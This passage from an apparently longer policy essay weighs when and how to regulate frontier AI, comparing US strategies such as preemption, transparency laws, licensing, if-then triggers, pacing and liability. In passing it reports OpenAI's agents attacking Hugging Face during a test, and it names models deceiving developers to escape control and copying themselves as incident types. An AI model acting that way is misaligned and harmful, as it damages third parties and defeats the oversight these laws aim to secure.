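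A government's executive branch can also move faster than its legislature. In September President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). By early December the White House had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. The same president or the next one can revoke an order like this, so it can shorten a gap in protection but doesn't replace a law.

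A rule on children's chatbots that starts in 2029 would still protect later users, but a rule meant to prevent an irreversible disaster would fail completely if the disaster happened in 2028.

### Fast spread or slow adoption?

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for a rule can get weaker as evidence accumulates. Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets, in which a small fault can spread and grow. They compare AI to a pandemic. Closing a border is most useful when a disease has barely arrived and doctors know little about it. A month later doctors know much more, but the disease is everywhere and closing the border achieves little.

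The epidemic analogy fits things that spread by copying. A dangerous set of model weights can spread from one server to 10,000 computers, as a disease spreads from the first patient. The analogy would also fit an AI agent that could copy itself to new machines. It fits a biased hiring program much less well, because an employer can switch the program off and the bias doesn't spread from one employer to another, though many employers may buy the same program.

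Early restrictions can also outlast their usefulness, as the 180-day email rule did. Kolt and colleagues want rules that change as information arrives. They observe that existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act, provide ways to change their rules but do not specify what evidence should prompt a change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish developing a new ability in a laboratory from building products that use it, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners got most of the benefit only after redesigning the buildings and the jobs inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes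 are dangerous and existing rules are strict. If so, society would see most problems developing and have time to respond. They favour resilience, such as better cyber defences, over attempts to stop the technology spreading, because they think such attempts would fail and concentrate power in a few companies.

Figures on use at work support them. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter, 16% of employees used it daily. McKinsey found that 37% of companies saw any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the best Remote Labor Index score rose sixteenfold, so AI's ability and its adoption move at different speeds.

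But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A criminal gang does not need to retrain its staff or satisfy a regulator before it tries a new attack tool, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks took only months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any public adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that defenders adopt AI too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month as AI made them easier to find. But a flaw stays open on each computer until the owner installs the fix, and installation still happens at a human pace.

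Their argument is therefore convincing for AI in offices, schools and hospitals, where governments have time to observe the effects before regulating. It is much less convincing for hacking and for accidents inside AI companies. It also gives no reason to expect adoption to stay slow if agents become able to do the reorganising that adoption requires.

### Money, users and votes

Even an enforceable and timely rule needs a majority to pass, and AI companies may become so important to the economy that legislators no longer dare to restrain them. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Fortune reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so they make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast.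 A law that slowed the next generation of models would threaten that growth and the suppliers and lenders who depend on it.

Ordinary savers are exposed too. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, and Reuters reported that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow data-centre construction. Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. A government may hesitate to pass laws that could set off a crash, but a crash that came anyway could make it more willing to regulate. Congress passed its largest financial reform in decades in 2010, two years after the banking crisis, when banks had lost much of their public support.

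Users are a second source of resistance. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But they may be less trapped than the students who wished everyone would leave TikTok, since a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use one. Barnett also points out that a limit on training new models can leave existing ones in use. Politicians should find it easier to defend denying voters a future product than taking away one they already use. Investors have more to lose from such a limit than voters do, because their money depends on the future product.

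The industry has spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed the midterm total.

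So far, though, legislators have moved towards stricter rules. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, but none of the three main bills pending in December, including Trahan's revised bill, would displace stronger state laws. After the summer's incidents, ARI (2026), the campaign group that Brad Carson heads, joined organisations as different as Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies in asking the Senate for binding safety standards.

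As AI has become familiar, public opinion has moved in the same direction. Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT, and 50% in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. By October 2026, most adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Familiarity may not be the cause, since the same years brought lawsuits, layoffs and alarming news, but these results count against the idea that mass use makes rules unpopular. Public support doesn't guarantee a law, however, because most legislators favoured some kind of privacy law and could not agree on one.

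An early law could prevent a better one. After a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated leaked in October, Hashim (2026) warned in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that passing it could "slam" the policy window shut, because legislators could say they had dealt with AI and turn their attention elsewhere. This is a real risk, but legislators have later expanded some modest first laws. The EU, for example, added a ban on sexual images to its AI Act within two years. A weak law does the most damage when it also stops states from passing stronger ones, as the ban on internet access taxes did.

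### Which rules expire first?

In the two-period example of regulatory timing, the result depended heavily on the share of harm a late rule could still prevent. That share varies so much between rules that a single deadline for regulating AI would be misleading.

| Rule | What would make it infeasible | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a particular model's weights private | Publication or theft | At once, for that model |
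| Keeping today's most dangerous abilities scarce by limiting large training runs | More efficient training | Perhaps 2 to 10 years |
| Tracking AI chips | Smuggling and sales to many small buyers | Gradually, and already partly for chips in use |
| Testing and inspecting the largest developers | Frontier training spreading to many companies or countries | Not soon, on present trends |
| Liability, chatbot safety for children, and rules on hiring software | Mainly political deadlock | No technical deadline |

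Rules on publishing weights are the most urgent. A duty to test the most capable models before release would preserve the choice without banning open models, though it would cause some delay. Chip records are less urgent, but they are inexpensive and get harder to compile with every shipment.

Inspection of the largest developers will probably remain enforceable for years, so the danger of delaying it is what a company might build in the meantime. If irreversible disaster is a serious possibility within a few years, inspection should be among the first rules adopted. If it is not, legislators can take longer to design the tests, provided that companies have to report incidents in the meantime. Without that requirement, a government could wait for years and learn only what the companies chose to publish.

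The internet's record is most useful for rules that have no technical deadline. Courts and legislatures can correct these rules late, as they did with addictive design, and slow adoption gives them time to see what goes wrong. People harmed before then will mostly have to rely on lawsuits, so it is very important that Congress not block those lawsuits while it waits.

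## Which timing policies for frontier AI are proposed or in force?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier AI, and Congress had passed none. American laws and proposals draw on five strategies: wait and correct problems later, build government expertise first, require approval before release, set triggers that bring rules into force, or rely on lawsuits. Supporters of these strategies often cite the early internet but draw different lessons from it.

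### Wait and correct

In 2024 Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would stop states from writing their own AI rules. He modeled it partly on the 1998 ban on new internet access taxes. Thierer wants AI developers to have the same freedom to experiment that early internet companies had.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. It covered nearly any law aimed specifically at AI, but not general laws such as those on fraud. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senate supporters tied the ban to federal broadband money and tried to shorten it to five years, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban had clearly lost by then and even Ted Cruz, its main Senate supporter,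 voted to remove it.

President Trump revived the idea in November, demanding "one Federal Standard", and issued an executive order the next month (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens some states' broadband funding, but a president cannot repeal a state law. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered one in June 2026. Their draft Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal duties on developers.

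Supporters of preemption are right that conflicting state rules are a problem. A developer cannot realistically train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may set the rules for the whole country. But the ten-year ban would have solved this by replacing state AI laws with what the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, calls "essentially nothing". States filled part of the gap when Congress failed to pass a privacy law, and the ban would have prevented them from doing the same for AI.

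Thierer can answer that Congress could still have acted at any time and that the ban would have expired, but the internet precedent makes neither point very reassuring. Congress has been free to pass a comprehensive privacy law since the 1990s and has not done so, and the internet tax ban was also supposed to expire but was made permanent.

### Build capacity first

Waiting also does not prepare a government to act later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments use the time to hire experts, gather information and create flexible legal powers, while mostly avoiding rules on how companies build AI. It argues that this preparation takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably regulate late and badly.

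Winter and Bullock compare the hands-off approach to the internet with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and think the internet approach looks better in hindsight. The Act made manufacturers of digital audio recorders limit repeated copying and pay royalties. It exempted ordinary computers, which soon became the main way to copy music, and in 1999 a court held that it did not cover an early MP3 player either. The Act is a fair example of a bad guess, but Winter and Bullock chose that example. Congress also acted early on credit files in 1970, and that law has lasted.

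Winter and Bullock distinguish two ways of getting information from companies. Transparency rules make companies publish it, so that outside researchers can check it. Reporting rules make companies send it to a government agency, which can see details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the largest developers, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

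California has gone furthest in practice. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He then requested the California report on frontier AI policy, which recommended transparency, incident reporting, independent assessment and whistleblower protections. The state included many of these recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

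California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

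Critics object that a company can comply with a transparency law by publishing a weak plan. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and that technology companies' record shows they cannot set their own safety rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes a similar case for SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws, but finds that California needs better ways to evaluate models and to get enough information about serious incidents. It adds that California has yet to deal with AI that automates AI research.

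Whether information is enough depends on how soon a disaster could happen. In their April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules may be necessary if very powerful AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three months later, so someone who agreed with the essay in April could reasonably want more than preparation now.

Later events support their advice on definitions. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. That figure understates the full cost because it leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how a cost threshold in a statute can go out of date. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to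 the law's main definitions each year from January 2027, although the legislature still has to adopt them.

### Approve before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for the most advanced models, under which a company would have to show that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on 3 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that independent organisations, not the government, would test the models, and that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

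In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) draws a lesson from the internet, writing that "We failed on social media (and still are)" and blaming Congress for letting technology companies regulate themselves. Licensing once had support within the industry too, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023.

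Opponents doubt that anyone can tell a dangerous model from a safe one well enough. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and compare three regulators:

| Regulator | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Safe models blocked for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones | 16 | 98 | About 6 |
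| Decides by tossing a coin | 10 | 490 | 49 |
| Bans everything | 20 | 980 | 49 |

With the skilled regulator, licensing is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a safe one. With the coin-tossing regulator, the ratio must exceed 49, the same threshold as for a complete ban. If a release could cause a catastrophe, the ratio might be in the thousands, and licensing would be worthwhile even with poor testing. Licensing with poor testing might not be worthwhile for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice.

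A regulator that wrongly blocks a model can later allow it, but nobody can recall open weights that were wrongly released. Delay also harms people if the blocked model would have found new drugs or fixed security flaws, and Winter and Bullock warn that research would continue in authoritarian countries anyway.

A licence for public release would also have come too late for the incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test. The draft SAFE AI Act deals with this better because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

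### Act on preset triggers

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer must secure the weights and restrict access before going further. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued for these commitments in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. If the danger never appears, developers have to do little beyond the testing.

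The internet's history is a good argument for setting in advance the condition that triggers regulation. The White House never defined what would count as a failure of self-regulation on privacy, so Congress could treat the FTC's unfavorable findings in 2000 as one more point to debate. If Congress had passed a law in 1997 that set that condition, those findings could have brought privacy rules into force automatically.

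Without a preset trigger, politicians tend to wait for a crisis. Solender (2026) notes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Congress last passed several big bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Even a crisis may not prompt them to act. In September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents and public warnings from AI company staff, House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a six-week recess and said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

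A trigger needs a safety margin because testing models and installing safeguards take time. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, takes a month to confirm a result and needs two more to install safeguards. A model could then be past the threshold for six months before the safeguards are in place. The threshold therefore has to be below the dangerous level by at least as much as AI might improve in that time. The best Remote Labor Index score nearly doubled in the autumn of 2026, so if a threshold had been set at half the dangerous level, one release could have scored just below it and the next could have almost reached the dangerous level.

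Companies can also rewrite their own triggers. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because competitors had not made the same one. This serious weakness of voluntary commitments supports putting the trigger in a law that covers every developer.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a related power over the pace of development. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, in effect letting it ban fully automated AI research. This is closer to the adaptive speed limit that economists have modelled than to an if-then rule, because CAISI would choose the limit and nothing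 in the bill would impose it automatically. That discretion would let CAISI respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but would also allow it not to act.

Support for such "pacing" grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says it asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would take a first step by having CAISI track the extent to which AI systems do AI research by themselves. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, has gone further by assessing a system of risk limits, which it thinks could make catastrophe much less likely.

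The Associated Press reported in September that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The same month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and three competitors, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Even if the suit fails, competitors that agree among themselves to slow down face a legal risk that they would avoid if they were obeying a government limit.

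The usual objection to pacing is that China would not slow down. An American limit would probably reduce the United States' lead somewhat, which is why the July statement calls for an international effort. But monitoring how fast AI research is being automated reduces that lead very little, and a government would need the information to negotiate any limit.

### Rely on liability

Under liability rules, companies can build what they like as long as they pay for the harm they cause, and no agency has to predict which models will be dangerous. Supporters of this approach and Thierer draw opposite lessons from Section 230. The supporters argue that Congress should not bar victims from suing before anyone knows what the harms will be.

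The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would help a victim like Hugging Face. California's AB 316, a narrower law in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously.

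Some legislators have proposed the reverse. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have shielded developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors used their products, provided the developers published technical details. The bill, which Congress did not pass, offered a conditional safe harbour more like the EU's rule for hosts than like Section 230.

The main weakness of liability is still that a company cannot lose more than it has. In the earlier example, this let a company worth $1 trillion ignore $9 billion of expected harm. To remedy this, law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts add punitive damages for the risk it took.

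How well this works depends on how common such near misses are. To make the company take account of the missing $9 billion, the extra damages in each case would have to be

$9 billion ÷ (chance of a near miss).

That comes to $90 billion if the chance is 1 in 10, and $900 billion, nearly everything the company has, if it is 1 in 100. American courts would not award either sum after a small accident, because the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. An accident costing $10 million would therefore support about $90 million in punitive damages. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would help up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. Larger risks require rules that apply before the harm, as well as liability.

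### Bills that combine strategies

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, relied mainly on gathering information but added an emergency power. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
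| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously |

If the outside organisation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, describes the proposal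 as a "visibility bill" with a "big stick".

Two details of the bill look like mistakes. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power for the new regulator to raise the thresholds but mentions none to lower them. Since training keeps getting more efficient, the regulator is more likely to need to lower them. The bill also defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected enormous benefits could use that test to justify an enormous risk.

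The July bill improved on the June draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the June definition of a critical safety incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The July version included these cases and narrowed the preemption of state law to transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. But these subjects are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the bill would still have displaced much of what those states had done. In the sponsors' announcement, published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards and warned that time to get AI policy right was running out.

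Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Hashim considers much weaker than the July bill. He argues that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

In September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different combination in the Senate. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published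 no text by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues do not list the draft among the three serious bills under consideration in December.

The SAFE AI Act combines the most policies: government testing, safety standards, limits on pace, liability and emergency orders. It also leaves states free to go further. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, emphasised in the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that Utah could still set safeguards. Only 18 months earlier, the House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

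### Do sunset and review clauses work?

Legislators can attach an end date or a mandatory review to any of these strategies. For example, the June draft set an end date for its preemption of state laws, and the July bill limited emergency orders to short periods. Such clauses have had mixed results.

Industries have often managed to get temporary protection renewed, as happened with the internet tax ban and private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress gave the spaceflight industry an eight-year "learning period" in which regulators mostly could not set safety rules to protect passengers. Congress has extended it repeatedly, and it now runs until 2028. Flights carrying paying passengers started much later than people had expected in 2004, which gave Congress some reason to extend the period, but companies also had a strong incentive to ask for extensions.

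End dates have worked against restrictions on industry. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. To end the ban, gun makers and gun owners' groups only had to prevent a vote on renewing it.

A deadline can also produce reform. The part of the Patriot Act that the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk was due to expire in June 2015. Edward Snowden had revealed the programme two years earlier, so members of Congress had new evidence and strong feelings about it. They let the provision lapse for a day and then replaced it with a narrower one that ended bulk collection. Earlier deadlines, when the public did not know about the programme, had passed with much less change.

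Reviews seem to work better when someone is assigned to do them. From 1976, about 36 American states passed laws that would abolish agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Around a dozen states later dropped or suspended the process, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept the process and had a permanent staff examine each agency. Its legislature has since abolished or merged more than 90 agencies.

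The closest example from internet law is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works but has the Librarian of Congress consider exemptions every three years. Security researchers and farmers repairing tractors have gained exemptions. But in 2012 the Librarian let an exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapse, and Congress had to restore it two years later. The Librarian cannot change the ban itself, but the regular reviews have kept parts of the law reasonably up to date.

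For AI, an end date on preemption is therefore weaker than it looks, because developers would campaign to renew the preemption. Putting an end date on safety rules is a bigger concession, because developers could end the rules by blocking a vote to renew them. It would be better to have an agency review safety rules on a schedule, with the power to change the thresholds itself, and to keep the rules in force in the meantime.

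### What is in force?

The table shows the status of each policy in early December 2026. Any bill introduced in the current Congress will expire in January 2027 unless it passes first.

| Measure | Main strategy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bar on state AI laws | Wait and correct | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 |
| Executive order against state AI laws | Wait and correct | Issued December 2025; does not repeal state laws |
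| Great American AI Act | Preemption with federal transparency duties | June 2026 draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced it |
| California's SB 53 | Build capacity | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Build capacity | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Build capacity | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Build capacity, with emergency orders | Introduced July 2026, since revised; not law |
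| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Federal testing | Introduced 2025; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Announced 3 December 2026; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing, pacing and liability | Discussion draft |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Monitoring for pacing | Proposed; not law |
| House "kill switch" bill | Emergency shutdown | Unveiled July 2026; not law |
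| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Duty of care and power to block | Under negotiation in September 2026; not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Liability | Introduced 2025; not law |
| California's AB 316 | Liability | In force since January 2026 |

The "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

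### What each strategy takes for granted

The strategies differ most in what they assume people can undo and what they expect governments to do well.

| Strategy | What has to be reversible | What government has to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and correct | Harm from AI, and companies' dependence on having no rules | Pass good laws later, against an established industry |
| Build capacity first | Whatever goes wrong during the preparation | Hire experts, protect secrets and act on what it learns |
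| Approve before release | A mistaken refusal | Test accurately and quickly |
| Act on preset triggers | Whatever happens between the warning and the response | Choose the right warning signs and keep to the plan |
| Rely on liability | Harm that money can compensate | Run courts that can trace the cause and collect the damages |

Supporters of waiting usually distrust government and doubt that legislators can write good rules for a young technology. But their strategy relies on Congress to write good rules later, when doing so is hardest because the industry is powerful and has customers and investors to protect. Thierer's position is more convincing for harms that courts and existing agencies can handle without Congress.

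Licensing, by contrast, depends little on future legislators but heavily on testers in its first few years, when they will have the least experience. Capacity-building would make those testers better, so the two strategies are more compatible than their supporters' arguments suggest. A government could begin with SB 53's reporting duties, use the reported information to design tests, and require approval only for models above a level that the tests can measure.

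Triggers and liability depend less on an agency's general skill, but each fails in a specific case. A trigger comes too late if the first sign of danger is the disaster itself, and liability falls short if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A bill can cover both cases by adding emergency powers, as the SAFE AI Act does, but officials must then be willing to use them against a company that may be worth over a trillion dollars.

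Most of these measures can operate together, but a bar on state laws prevents states from trying the others. If Congress adopted a weak version of any strategy and preempted the rest, the country would depend on that one choice being right, or on Congress noticing that it was wrong.
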